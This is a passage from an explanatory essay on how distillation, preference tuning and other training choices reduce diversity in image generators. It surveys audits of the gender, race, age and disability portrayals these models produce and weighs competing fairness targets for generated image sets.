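For example, suppose the teacher draws 80% sitting cats and 20% lying cats, and the student draws only sitting ones. The student then gives every picture of a sitting cat 1.25 times the teacher's probability. Training compares the slopes of the two log-probabilities, and a constant factor doesn't change a slope, so the comparison shows no error. In practice, developers add noise to the pictures before comparing them. This blurs the two kinds together and gives the student some signal about the missing lying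 cats, but the signal can be too weak.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, measured the loss of diversity in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They generated ten pictures for each of 100 prompts and computed how much their embeddings differed on average. The teacher scored 0.269 and the four-step student 0.214, a drop of about 20%. When they used the teacher for the first step and left the student's other three steps unchanged, the score rose to 0.312, higher than the teacher's own. The first step sets features such as the layout and main colours, so if the student repeats these across pictures, little is left to vary.

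Some fast models lose less diversity than this. In Rassin and colleagues' tests, Stable Diffusion XL had a scaled entropy of 0.59, compared with 0.52 for one fast version, SDXL-Turbo, and 0.58 for another, SDXL-LCM. FLUX.1 schnell scored about the same as the slower FLUX.1-dev.

The training objective is one reason for such differences. *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching* (2025) describes alternative objectives that are less prone to dropping kinds of picture. In *sDMD*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2026) added a term that encourages the student to cover all the teacher's kinds, and got more varied pictures from FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image in two to four steps. But the objective can't be the whole explanation, since Goodfellow pointed out that GANs collapsed even with objectives that should have penalised missing kinds. Tang's measure uses embeddings, so we can't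 use it to identify which labels the student lost.

### Tuning on human preferences

Developers also tune generators to make pictures that people like. They first train a reward model, which scores pictures to predict which ones people would choose. One common tuning method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), generates a group of pictures for a prompt, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

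Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, explain why this narrows the output. Suppose a prompt can produce several kinds of picture, where kind k has share w_k and average score r_k. Tuning tries to raise the overall average:

J = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

The highest possible value comes from giving the whole share to the best-scoring kind. Variety adds nothing, because the reward model scores each picture without seeing the others, just as a GAN's discriminator does. In an idealised version of the training, the shares change at the rate

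dw_k/dt = w_k × (r_k − J)

so every kind that scores above the current average grows and every kind below it shrinks. A tiny advantage is enough. If front views of an elephant score 0.80 and side views 0.78, and each starts with half the pictures, front views reach 88% after 100 units of training time and 99.8% after 300.

Developers can slow this down with a penalty for moving away from the original model. But Liu and colleagues found that the usual penalty is weakest in the early steps of sampling, which affect diversity most. In their measurements, the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity.

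Their remedy has two parts. First, a program sorts the pictures for each prompt into groups that look alike and adds a bonus of 0.7 × √(N/n) to each picture's score, where N is the number of pictures and n is the size of the picture's group. If 16 of 20 pictures show the front of the elephant and 4 show its side, the bonus is 0.78 for a front view and 1.57 for a side view. Second, they apply a stronger penalty to the first few steps and none to the rest.

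Liu and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev. Average differences between pictures were 14% to 19% larger than with ordinary GRPO, and quality scores were slightly higher. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they ran ordinary GRPO without its penalty, which they say slows improvement too much. Diversity still fell during training, but more slowly than with ordinary GRPO. They don't report the untuned models' diversity score alongside these results, so it's unclear how much of the original variety survived. The bonus rewards any visual difference, so a new camera angle can earn it as easily as a different kind of person.

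The reward model affects which people appear in the winning pictures. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) started with pictures of people from different groups, made from neutral prompts such as "A photo of a doctor", and adjusted the starting noise to raise the score. With a reward model called HPS, 89% of the people who had not looked white at first looked white afterwards, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. Reward models also tended to give men higher scores in male-dominated occupations and women higher scores in female-dominated ones. Because these experiments changed the noise and not the model, they show which way the scores push the pictures, but not how far ordinary tuning would shift them.

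Selecting pictures by quality can have a similar effect. Zameshina and colleagues studied a GAN that drew faces, and a classifier labelled 4.64% of them as Black and 71.55% as white. When a program chose each face from up to 40 candidates by an automatic quality score, the Black share fell to zero and the white share rose to 81.25%. The last figure is exactly 13/16, so the sample may have been as small as 16 faces. Sixteen faces drawn without selection would include no Black person 47% of the time.

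### Training on synthetic images

Generated pictures can end up in the training data of later models, so a loss of diversity from any of the other causes may compound. Suppose a label starts at 20% and each new model halves its odds. If every model trains only on its predecessor's pictures, the label's share falls to 11%, then 6%, then 3%. Mixing in real pictures eventually stops the decline. If half of each new training set is real pictures, and 20% of those have the label, its share in the output settles at about 7%.

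These rates are only illustrative. The real effect depends on how many synthetic pictures enter the data and how developers filter them. Abdel Magid and colleagues warn that the biases of reward models, which developers also use to filter training data, could compound in this way, but they did not test this.

### Do rare labels lose the most?

According to premise 2 of the argument for user tools, minority attributes lose the most. This is often true, but none of these causes guarantees it for every rare label.

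A generator that copies its training data faithfully gives each label the share it had in the data, which may already be too low. Captions reduce the share of labels that people mention in them, which are usually unusual ones such as female mechanics. A rare label that nobody mentions, such as a slightly odd shade of grey on a car, doesn't lose its share this way.

Guidance can even make a rare label more common. Cowboy hats might appear in 20% of pictures of Texans and 10% of pictures in general. With w = 3, the formula would put hats on 56% of Texans. Guidance thus exaggerates what is distinctive about a prompt, whether or not it is common. If women are less common in pictures of surgeons than in pictures generally, guidance reduces their share further, which reinforces the stereotype that surgeons are men.

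Preference tuning pushes a generator towards the kind of image that the reward model scores highest, even if that kind makes up only 1% of the generator's output before tuning. If the reward model gives lower scores to images of minority groups, as HPS and ImageReward appear to do, those groups will appear less often after tuning.

The case for premise 2 is strongest for distillation. Dropping a kind of image with share r adds only −ln(1 − r) to the reverse divergence, which is 0.22 for a 20% share and 0.02 for a 2% share. A student model that can't reproduce every kind therefore increases the divergence least by dropping the rarest ones, whatever they show. Tang and colleagues did not test label by label whether real student models do this.

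When models are trained on synthetic pictures, rare labels can disappear by chance, even if every model reproduces the label shares in its training data exactly. A label with a 1% share has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100 pictures, while a label with a 20% share is almost certain to appear. Large training sets make such losses unlikely except for very rare labels or combinations of labels. But once a label is gone, later models can't recover it without new real pictures.

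## Which people the generators draw by default

When a prompt asks only for a person, two leading commercial generators draw someone white almost every time, but one usually draws a woman and the other a man. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested the January 2026 versions of Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Each model made 400 pictures for each of four prompts, for a total of 3,200. Software labelled 95.9% of the people in Google's pictures and 96.9% of those in OpenAI's as white. It labelled 93.7% of the people in Google's pictures as women, compared with 29.4% in OpenAI's.

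| Prompt (followed by "photorealistic") | Women, GPT Image 1.5 | Women, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| a person | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| an individual | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| someone | 72.5% | 99.5% |

OpenAI's model drew almost only men for "a human being" but mostly women for "someone", although the prompts mean almost the same thing. With 400 pictures per prompt, chance rarely moves a share by more than 5 percentage points, so it doesn't explain these differences. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Without the pictures for "someone", women would make up 15% of OpenAI's set.

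The software classified none of the 1,600 people in Google's pictures as Black or Asian. In OpenAI's pictures, it classified 38 people as Black and 6 as Asian. The average apparent age was 26.5 in Google's pictures and 31.7 in OpenAI's.

The labels came from DeepFace, an open-source program that estimates gender, race and age from a face. It has only two gender categories, and because the people in the images don't exist, its estimates can only describe how they look. Balestri did not check the labels against human judgments.

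A separate measurement of skin colour shows how broad the label "white" can be. Balestri's program removed the eyes, eyebrows and lips, corrected for the lighting, and matched the remaining colour to the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest). For every prompt, about 90% or more of the OpenAI faces were type I or II. But when Google's model drew "a person", 71% of the faces were type III or IV. Even if all 65 of Google's people not labelled white came from this prompt, more than half of the faces drawn for it would have been labelled white despite having skin of type III or darker.

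Balestri suggests that blush and other warm makeup make women's skin measure as darker. That may explain part of the result for Google's model. But skin tones in OpenAI's images barely changed between the prompts "a human being", which produced almost only men, and "someone", which produced mostly women.

### Eight open models, and who is missing

Freely available models differ just as much in which gender they draw. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. Each model generated 1,000 faces from the prompt "A photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing", and FairFace, another face classifier, labelled them.

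| Model | Women | Under 40 | Black | Black women under 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX Schnell | 36.0% | 78.5% | 8.8% | 1.9% |
| Proteus | 3.0% | 91.6% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 17.2% | 97.4% | 13.9% | 0.6% |
| SANA | 95.1% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Hunyuan-DiT | 82.2% | 94.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen-Image | 12.7% | 82.1% | 20.1% | 1.7% |
| Kolors | 46.2% | 93.0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Wan2.1 | 47.2% | 98.1% | 20.0% | 6.4% |
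| World population (estimate) | 49.7% | 62.7% | 16.9% | 5.3% |

The world figures for race are rough, because Wei and colleagues assigned most countries to a single racial group.

Age is the most consistent gap. About 37% of the world's people are 40 or older, but their share in these pictures ranges from zero to 21.5%. Wei and colleagues also divided the faces into 24 combinations of gender, race and age. On average, a model drew 16 or 17 of these combinations less than 1% of the time each. Seven of the eight rarest combinations were of people aged 60 or over.

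Many generators, including Proteus, SANA and Kolors, draw mostly white people by default, but about 90% of Hunyuan-DiT's faces looked Asian. A model's country of origin predicted little about which people it drew. Writing the prompt in Chinese raised the share of white faces in three of the four Chinese models, including Hunyuan-DiT. In the fourth, Kolors, it cut the share of women from 46.2% to 0.3%, although the Chinese prompt did not mention gender.

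Wei and colleagues single out young Black women as a group that separate counts of age, gender and race can miss. If these traits were independent in the output of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, multiplying their shares (0.974 × 0.172 × 0.139) would put young Black women at 2.3% of its pictures, but they made up only 0.6%. Wan2.1 drew more young Black women than their share of the world's population, but they made up 6.4% of its pictures rather than the 9.3% its separate totals imply. FLUX Schnell and Qwen-Image also fell short, but only by about six and four pictures in a thousand, which could easily be chance. The other four models drew so few Black people that a count of race alone would show the problem.

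### Jobs, places and surnames

The first large audits mostly used prompts that named jobs or character traits. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2023) found that the resulting images exaggerated existing gender and racial disparities, and that asking for the opposite of a stereotype helped only a little. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) covered 146 occupations and found that DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion overrepresented white people and men.

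*Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (Basu, Babu and Pruthi, 2023) asked people in 27 countries whether generated pictures of everyday things, such as houses, resembled their own surroundings. When the prompt named no country, the pictures best matched surroundings in the United States, followed by India.

More recent audits show that the language of the prompt matters. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) used English and German prompts for 151 occupations to generate 21,140 pictures with five models from 2024 or earlier. The FairFace classifier then labelled each face as white, Black, Asian or Indian.

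| Model | White, English prompts | White, German prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 43% | 46% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 68% | 97% |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 70% | 81% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 87% | 94% |
| Playground v2.5 | 91% | 88% |

One possible reason for the jump in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is that German captions in its training data came mostly with pictures of white people. Another is that the model processes German poorly and falls back on a generic face. Klassert and colleagues found that pictures from German prompts generally matched the text less well, but did not test either explanation.

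They report less gender bias in German. Women's share in construction and maintenance jobs was 14% with English prompts and 30% with German ones, while in healthcare and social services it fell from 72% to 59%. But German job titles usually have a gender. A "Buchhalter" is a male accountant, although the word can be generic, and a "Buchhalterin" is a woman. The German prompts included both forms, and the sector figures appear to include these prompts. Masculine titles would reduce the share of women among nurses, and feminine titles would increase it among bricklayers, so both sectors would move toward an even split without any change in which gender the model associates with the job. With the plain masculine titles alone, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Playground v2.5 drew more than 80% men.

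The same problem affects the comparison with the workforce. Klassert and colleagues compared the pictures with February 2024 figures from Germany's Federal Employment Agency and found that the models did not generally exaggerate real gender differences. In technical jobs, every model except Playground v2.5 drew a smaller share of men than the German workforce has. If prompts with feminine job titles such as "Buchhalterin" (female accountant) count toward these totals, the models look more balanced than they are by default. The official job sectors also match the 151 occupations only loosely.

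Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, prompted models with information that is related to race but doesn't name it. American discrimination law has long used such proxies. For example, a lender's refusal to serve certain neighbourhoods can be evidence of racial discrimination. The researchers chose 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames for which the US Census Bureau publishes racial breakdowns, which gave each prompt its own benchmark. They could compare pictures of "a person from Baltimore", for instance, with the city's population.

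Researchers tested Imagen 4 Fast, Flux Schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, generating 100 pictures per prompt with each. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the pictures and agreed fairly well with two human raters, except on who looked Hispanic. For the labels to match the census, an average of 31% of the pictures from Imagen and Flux and 45% of those from Stable Diffusion would have needed a different label. Chance alone would account for only about 6% in samples of this size.

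All three models drew too few Black people. Imagen drew the fewest, 172 in 15,000 pictures. It was below the census share for every prompt where that share was above 5%, and its largest shortfalls were for places and surnames where more than 40% of the people are Black.

All the models came within 10% of the census for Schmidt, Chen and Kim, surnames that point to a particular national origin. They did much worse with surnames such as Charles, which many Black Americans have but doesn't point to one country. Such a name may carry too little information to move the model from its default.

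Compared with the census, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo drew too many Asian people for "a CEO" and "an actor" and too few for "a nail technician". Its pictures were the furthest from the census but had the widest range of skin tones, so a model's pictures can be varied without matching the population.

### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI's addendum on its GPT-4o generator also reports results for prompts that ask for a group of people, such as "generate an image of three construction workers". The entropies are scaled from 0 to 1.

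| | DALL·E 3, individuals | GPT-4o, individuals | DALL·E 3, groups | GPT-4o, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
| Entropy, gender | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Entropy, race | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Entropy, skin tone | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

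GPT-4o improved on every entropy measure, and most of the increase in variety came from drawing more Black people. However, the share of East Asian people fell by more than two thirds. Both generators drew almost no Southeast Asian people and nobody with very dark skin.

If all the pictures of individuals were pooled, their overall split of 79% men would give a gender entropy of 0.74, but OpenAI reports 0.27. The company most likely averaged the entropies of separate prompts, since more than half of these prompts produced only one gender. Groups score higher partly because twenty pictures of three workers each show sixty people, which gives the model more chances to vary.

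Balestri later found that 96.9% of the people in pictures from GPT Image 1.5 were white. Comparing this figure with OpenAI's doesn't establish that OpenAI's image generators became less diverse after GPT-4o, because the tests differed. OpenAI's prompts included jobs and moods, while Balestri's mentioned neither, and in Balestri's results a single change of wording moved the share of men from 99% to 28%. OpenAI and Balestri also used different racial categories. Balestri used GPT Image 1.5 through a programming interface, while OpenAI's test prompts reached DALL·E 3 through a chat model, which can reword prompts.

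Results for DALL·E 3 show how large the effect of such differences can be. OpenAI found 90% white people and 86% men, while Klassert and colleagues found 43% white people with English prompts and an even gender split. Klassert's team used different prompts, including some for groups, and only four ethnic categories. Automatic prompt rewriting may also have worked differently in the two tests. The white shares differ by 47 percentage points, more than the gap between OpenAI's figure for GPT-4o and Balestri's for GPT Image 1.5.

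To track a trend across versions, researchers would have to run the same prompts and classifier on each one. OpenAI did this for DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o, but not in its cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5.

### Share and portrayal

The figures so far mostly measure shares, meaning how often a group appears. Portrayal is how members of a group look when they do appear. Either can be skewed without the other. If half the doctors in a set of images are women, but all the women are young and the men are of all ages, the gender share is even but the portrayal of women is narrow.

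Mucher and colleagues measured how alike faces were within each racial group. They used embeddings from a face-recognition network and subtracted the average similarity between groups from the average similarity within a group. Black faces were especially alike, even in Flux Schnell, whose faces were otherwise the most varied. The difference for Black faces in that model was 0.110, on a scale where identical faces have a similarity of 1.

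In Imagen's pictures, faces in the darkest skin range had an average similarity of 0.405, compared with 0.183 for the next darkest range, but the darkest range contained only 40 faces. Part of the difference may come from the measuring tool, because a face-recognition network trained mostly on white faces may be worse at telling Black faces apart. A comparison with photographs of real people would help to separate the tool's effect from the generator's.

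Models also differ in the skin tones they give people of the same group. On a lightness scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), the people labelled Black averaged 31.5 in Stable Diffusion's pictures, 48.0 in Flux's and 50.1 in Imagen's. Two models could therefore draw the same number of Black people but show very different ranges of skin colour.

The study of attractiveness by Alvero and colleagues separates how generators portray groups from how often they draw them. Its main prompts named the group, as in "a Nigerian female lawyer", and each generator received equal numbers of requests for 14 racial, ethnic and national groups. The researchers scored the faces with three programs that predict how attractive people would find them. One program ranked white faces highest and another ranked Korean faces highest, but all three ranked Nigerian faces lowest, with Black and Ethiopian faces just above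 them.

The programs may be biased towards white faces, so Alvero and colleagues also ran them on photographs of real people. The gap between white and Black faces was much smaller in the photographs (0.23, 0.38 and 0.03 standard deviations) than in the generated pictures (0.61, 0.74 and 0.17). A constant bias towards white faces can't explain this difference. But the programs could respond more strongly to flattering light or smooth skin on white faces than on Black ones, and their scores correlate only moderately with human ratings (0.48 to 0.61).

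Pictures of disabled people are the clearest examples of narrow portrayal. Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026), in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, made 119,680 pictures with 17 models, including Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini. Their 352 prompts described people with and without a disability in various places and activities. For "disabled" and "mobility impaired", every model drew mostly wheelchair users. In the United States, however, cognitive disabilities are slightly more common than mobility impairments (13.8% of adults versus 12.2%).

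The researchers then sorted the pictures into ten clusters by appearance. Two clusters showed mainly older people in wheelchairs, one with men in public places and the other with women at home or in social settings. At least 90% of the pictures in both came from prompts that mentioned a disability or impairment, so wheelchair users rarely appeared without such a prompt. The pictures in these two clusters also looked the most alike, with Vendi scores of 1.96 each, compared with 2.05 to 2.86 for the others.

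Mentioning a disability also changed people's apparent age. Old white women appeared 11.4 times as often with the word "disabled" as without it, and young white women only 0.31 times as often. The first figure is so large partly because the models otherwise draw few old people. A still picture can show a disability only through something visible, which partly explains why the models draw wheelchairs but not why the people in them are old.

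CLIP also gave the wheelchair pictures the highest scores for matching a description of a disabled person. A developer who used CLIP to choose the most faithful pictures would therefore tend to keep the stereotypical ones and discard the rest.

In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a similar default in two older models, DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL. They compared 100 pictures of "a person with a disability" with pictures of people with a mobility impairment, blind people and deaf people. In both models, the general prompt gave pictures most like those of people with a mobility impairment, and this tendency was stronger in Stable Diffusion XL.

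They also studied how the models portrayed people with mental disorders. In an automatic analysis, Stable Diffusion XL's pictures scored as more negative, but human raters thought DALL·E 3's were. DALL·E 3 drew more detailed scenes, which may have conveyed more emotion to people than to the software. Researchers can count wheelchairs fairly reliably, but judgments about whether a portrayal is demeaning depend more on the person or software making them.

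Specifying a facial expression can change who appears in an image when the prompt doesn't describe the person. Wei and colleagues added words such as "happy", "sad" and "disgusted" to their portrait prompt. Negative emotions produced more men, more middle-aged people and more white people than the neutral prompt did. Software rated 46% of the "disgusted" faces as low in attractiveness, compared with 3.4% of the neutral ones. Grimacing may explain much of that difference, but it doesn't explain the change in gender or race.

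## What fairness asks of a set of images

Auditors can count how many of a generator's pictures of doctors show men, but to judge whether the result is unfair, they have to decide what mix the generator should have produced. People disagree about what that mix is, and about whom a skewed set of pictures harms.

### Varied but unfair, uniform but accurate

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, used Stable Diffusion XL to generate 10,000 pictures of each of 32 occupations and labelled the faces with their own software. About 62% of the doctors looked white and 6% looked Black. Of the security guards, 7% looked white and 88% looked Black. A set with equal numbers of doctors and guards would be reasonably diverse, at 35% white, 47% Black and 18% other groups. But it would be hard to call fair, because 94% of the Black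 people in it would be guards and 90% of the white people would be doctors.

In other cases a uniform set is accurate. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivBench, a test built from 60 prompts. Twenty, such as "CEO" and "farmer", leave gender and race open, so the researchers expect variety. The other forty imply a gender or a race through the word itself ("actress"), a rule (only baptised men can become pope) or the historical record (a database search for kings of France returned only men). Google's Gemini got such cases wrong in 2024, when it drew racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers.

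Some of these classifications are debatable. Friedrich and colleagues treat "president of the United States" as male because no woman has held the office. That is right for a picture of a past president, but a novelist might use the same words for a future one.

The researchers scored nine models on two kinds of error: including labels that don't belong and never including labels that do. Only Adobe's Firefly showed a marked tendency to add labels that didn't belong. Most of the others had too little variety where the researchers expected it. As defined, the scores measure coverage, which is a much weaker requirement than fairness. They record whether a label appears, not how often, so one woman among a hundred CEOs would be enough for full marks on gender.

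### What kind of harm a picture can do

Researchers call it an allocational harm when a person is denied something specific, such as a loan that a bank refuses them because of their race. AlDahoul and colleagues give the example of an Amazon system for judging job applicants that marked down résumés containing phrases associated with women.

Pictures can cause representational harm by leaving a group out, showing it mainly in low-status roles or making its members all look alike. Nobody has been denied anything, so there is no decision to appeal and often no identifiable victim. *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence* (Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel, 2026) reports both absence and stereotyped presentation in a set of 1,344 pictures from DALL·E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, to degrees that varied with the prompt and the platform.

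Representational harm may lead to allocational harm. A manager who has mostly seen male surgeons may find a female candidate less convincing, and a girl who has mostly seen male surgeons may never apply. One can also argue that a demeaning picture wrongs the people it shows whatever viewers come to believe, much as an insult is wrong even if nobody believes it. Experiments on viewers can't settle that claim. It is most plausible for degrading portrayals. For example, none of the 10,000 pictures of "a terrorist" generated by Stable Diffusion XL showed a white person, and the most common group was Middle Eastern. The claim is much less plausible for a set of doctors with eight women instead of ten.

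### Whether pictures change beliefs

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) studied this question in search results rather than AI-generated pictures. For *Online images amplify gender bias*, they collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 occupations and social roles, and hired 6,392 people to judge the gender of the faces. They scored each category from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). For the 685 occupations they could match to American workforce data, the average score was 0.15 in the images and 0.08 in the workforce. Those scores correspond to 57.5% and 54% men, a gap of only 3.5 percentage points even though one score is nearly double the other. The averages may hide larger errors, because jobs shown as too male can cancel out jobs shown as too female.

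Guilbeault and colleagues then ran an experiment that 423 Americans completed. Participants in two groups each googled 22 occupations, with one group looking for pictures and the other for texts in Google News. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated which gender they associated with the occupation, again from −1 to 1. The researchers compared the strength of these associations, ignoring their direction.

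On the resulting scale from 0 to 1, associations were 0.06 stronger in the picture group than in either of the others. This is roughly the difference between thinking a job is 65% male and thinking it is 68% male. Reading texts had no measurable effect. Some occupations shifted much more, such as "model", whose average rating was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group.

Participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how much faster people pair men with science and women with the arts than the reverse. The picture group showed a stronger bias than the control group, even three days later, but did not differ significantly from the text group right after the experiment. Guilbeault and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive. Their main result also has limits, because participants rated each job just after choosing a picture of it, when the picture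 was fresh in their minds, and because a stronger association isn't necessarily less accurate.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results were white men. Participants looked at photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times, then saw the AI pictures, three at a time for a second and a half, and did it another 100 times. Their choices of white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The two changes differ by 7 percentage points, or 0.46 standard deviations, a moderate effect.

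Only 44.3% of American financial managers are men, so the pictures clearly showed too many white men. It is less clear whether the participants ended up further from the truth. Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that the question has no definitive right answer, since participants were asked for a best guess ("most likely") rather than a share. In a separate task, where people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving right, an accurate algorithm improved their judgments roughly as much as a biased one distorted them. Accurate pictures might therefore also correct beliefs, though the researchers did not test this.

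AlDahoul and colleagues compared uniform sets of AI-generated faces with mixed ones in four experiments with American participants. Each participant saw six pictures, answered questions about each and then made an overall estimate. For each of the four questions, another 135 people answered without seeing any pictures.

| Estimate | Uniform set | Mixed set | Effect of uniform set |
|---|---|---|---|
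| White share of US chefs, dietitians or journalists | Six white people | One person from each of six racial groups | Not significant |
| Male share of US accountants, mathematicians or tailors | Six men | Three men, three women | Higher estimates |
| Share of Middle Eastern men with beards | Six men with beards | Men with varying facial hair | Higher estimates |
| Share of Middle Eastern women who cover their heads | Six with head coverings | Three with, three without | Higher estimates |

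The mixed sets lowered the estimates in all four experiments. It made no significant difference whether participants thought an AI or an artist had made the pictures. AlDahoul and colleagues chart the answers and mark which differences are statistically significant, but they don't state the average shifts. They chose their sample sizes to detect an effect of half a standard deviation.

They describe lower estimates as less biased but did not compare any estimate with the true share. For accountants, the description probably fits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Women as a percent of total employed in selected occupations, 2011* (2012) put women at 61% of American accountants and auditors, so a lower estimate of the male share is more accurate until it falls below 39%. But someone who took the mixed set of journalists as a representative sample would conclude that about 17% of American journalists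 are white, which is far too low. The questions about each picture, which covered race and gender in the first two experiments, may have drawn participants' attention to the traits they then had to estimate.

These experiments give reasonable evidence that a few pictures can shift what people say about a group a few minutes later. Where the researchers reported the size of the shift, it was usually a few percentage points. The researchers did not test whether the shift affects whom people hire or which careers they choose. Repeated exposure could add up over the years, or each effect could fade before people see the next picture.

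### Mirroring the data or the world

Some people would prefer developers not to set any target. They see a generator as a summary of the pictures people have made, and think a company that adjusts the mix replaces that record with its own opinion. *Evaluating diversity and stereotypes amongst AI generated representations of healthcare providers*, a study of DALL·E, values generators partly as such a record, because they learn from real-world data on "a scale that humans cannot replicate in cross-sectional studies and surveys". OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) acknowledges that automatic changes to a prompt can alter its meaning, carry biases of their own and go against what the user wants.

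The main reply is that the data don't match the world. Rios-Sialer makes this point about language models' training text, and it applies to pictures too. Men made up a larger share of the people in Google's images than of the American workforce, and Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online* describes an analysis of 1.4 million online images in which women looked younger than men across occupations.

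*Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* compares the share of men in Google Images results for "person", searched in the local language in 37 countries, with each country's gender inequality score. Women are roughly half the population almost everywhere, so if the results show more men in less equal countries, the difference reflects women's standing there rather than their share of the population.

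Generators don't reliably match their training data either. AlDahoul and colleagues took 88,714 faces from LAION-5B, which they say Stable Diffusion XL was trained on. Half were women and 63% were white. When they asked the model for "a photo of a person", only 35% of the people it generated were women and 47% were white. A third were Black, but only 3% were Asian and 5% Indian, although more than half of the world's people live in Asia. The comparison is rough because they selected the training pictures by words such as "woman", "man" and "child", and pictures with those words in their captions may show a different mix of people than pictures with captions like the prompt.

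Anyone who wants a generator's images to match the real world rather than its training data is still choosing a target, and has to specify which place and year the images should match.

### Four targets for twenty doctors

If a user asks for twenty pictures of "a doctor" and the generator follows the average that OpenAI reported for GPT-4o, about four of them will show women. How many should show women for the set to be fair?

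According to the OECD's *Doctors by age, gender and category*, women made up more than half of all doctors for the first time in 2023, on average across the OECD's mostly wealthy member countries. Data USA, a website that compiles public statistics, puts their share in the United States at 40.9% in 2024. The table also includes a 1990 figure from the OECD's *Women make up most of the health sector workers* (2017).

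| Target | Women among twenty doctors |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 10 |
| OECD average, 2023 (over 50%) | 10 or 11 |
| Latvia, Estonia or Lithuania, 2023 (over 70%) | 14 or more |
| United States, 2024 (40.9%) | 8 |
| Japan or Korea, 2023 (about 25%) | 5 |
| OECD average, 1990 (29%) | 6 |
| Countering the stereotype by reversing the default | 16 |
| The user's purpose | Anywhere from 0 to 20 |

Four women is too few by every standard in the table except, perhaps, a particular user's purpose. People can therefore criticise the default without agreeing on a target, though it is harder to agree on what should replace it.

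Equal shares are the simplest choice, and AlDahoul and colleagues call them perhaps the most intuitive. Nobody has to look up workforce figures or argue about which country's to use, and a group's past exclusion from a job doesn't count against it. But what counts as equal depends on the list of labels. AlDahoul and colleagues trained their software on a face collection with seven racial groups, but merged two of them, East Asian and Southeast Asian. With seven equal groups, these two would together get 29% of the pictures, but as one of six groups they get 17%, a reduction of about two fifths.

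The best argument for population shares is that people learn from pictures, so the pictures should be accurate. A newspaper illustrating an article about the medical profession has good reason to want this. But it can be hard to choose the population. In 2023, the right number of women in a set of twenty doctors could be anything from 5 to 14 or more, depending on the country. An illustrator in Tokyo working on a textbook for Latvian schools has at least two populations to choose from. The shares also change over time: the OECD average for women rose from 29% in 1990 to 38% in 2000 and 46% in 2015. Accurate shares also mean that small groups rarely appear. If 1% of doctors belong to a group, 82% of random sets of twenty would include none of them.

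Researchers can also switch from one target to another without noticing. The study of DALL·E's healthcare workers gives an even split of men and women the full 5 points for diversity. DALL·E averaged 3.2, which the study describes as a good match for a physician workforce that is 37% female. On this scale, a set that matched the workforce exactly would score 3.7, and a set would have to overrepresent women to score 5.

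A set that counters a stereotype makes sense if viewers have already seen too many pictures that support it. Suppose 80% of the doctors in the other pictures people see are men, and people see as many of those pictures as generated ones. Generating sixteen women out of twenty would then make the overall mix even. But nobody knows what else a given viewer has seen. If only one picture in ten came from the generator, even twenty women out of twenty would raise women's overall share to just 28%. This target also requires developers to mislead people who want information. Sixteen out of twenty might be about right in Estonia, where most doctors are already women, but in Japan it would be more than three times the real share.

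The remaining option is to choose the mix based on the user's purpose. A film set in an American hospital in 2011 might need seven women, since women were 34% of US physicians and surgeons that year, while a campaign to recruit female surgeons might need twenty. No general rule could give both answers. Rios-Sialer argues, about language models, that diversity is meaningful only in context, and that the people with a stake in the output should say which differences matter.

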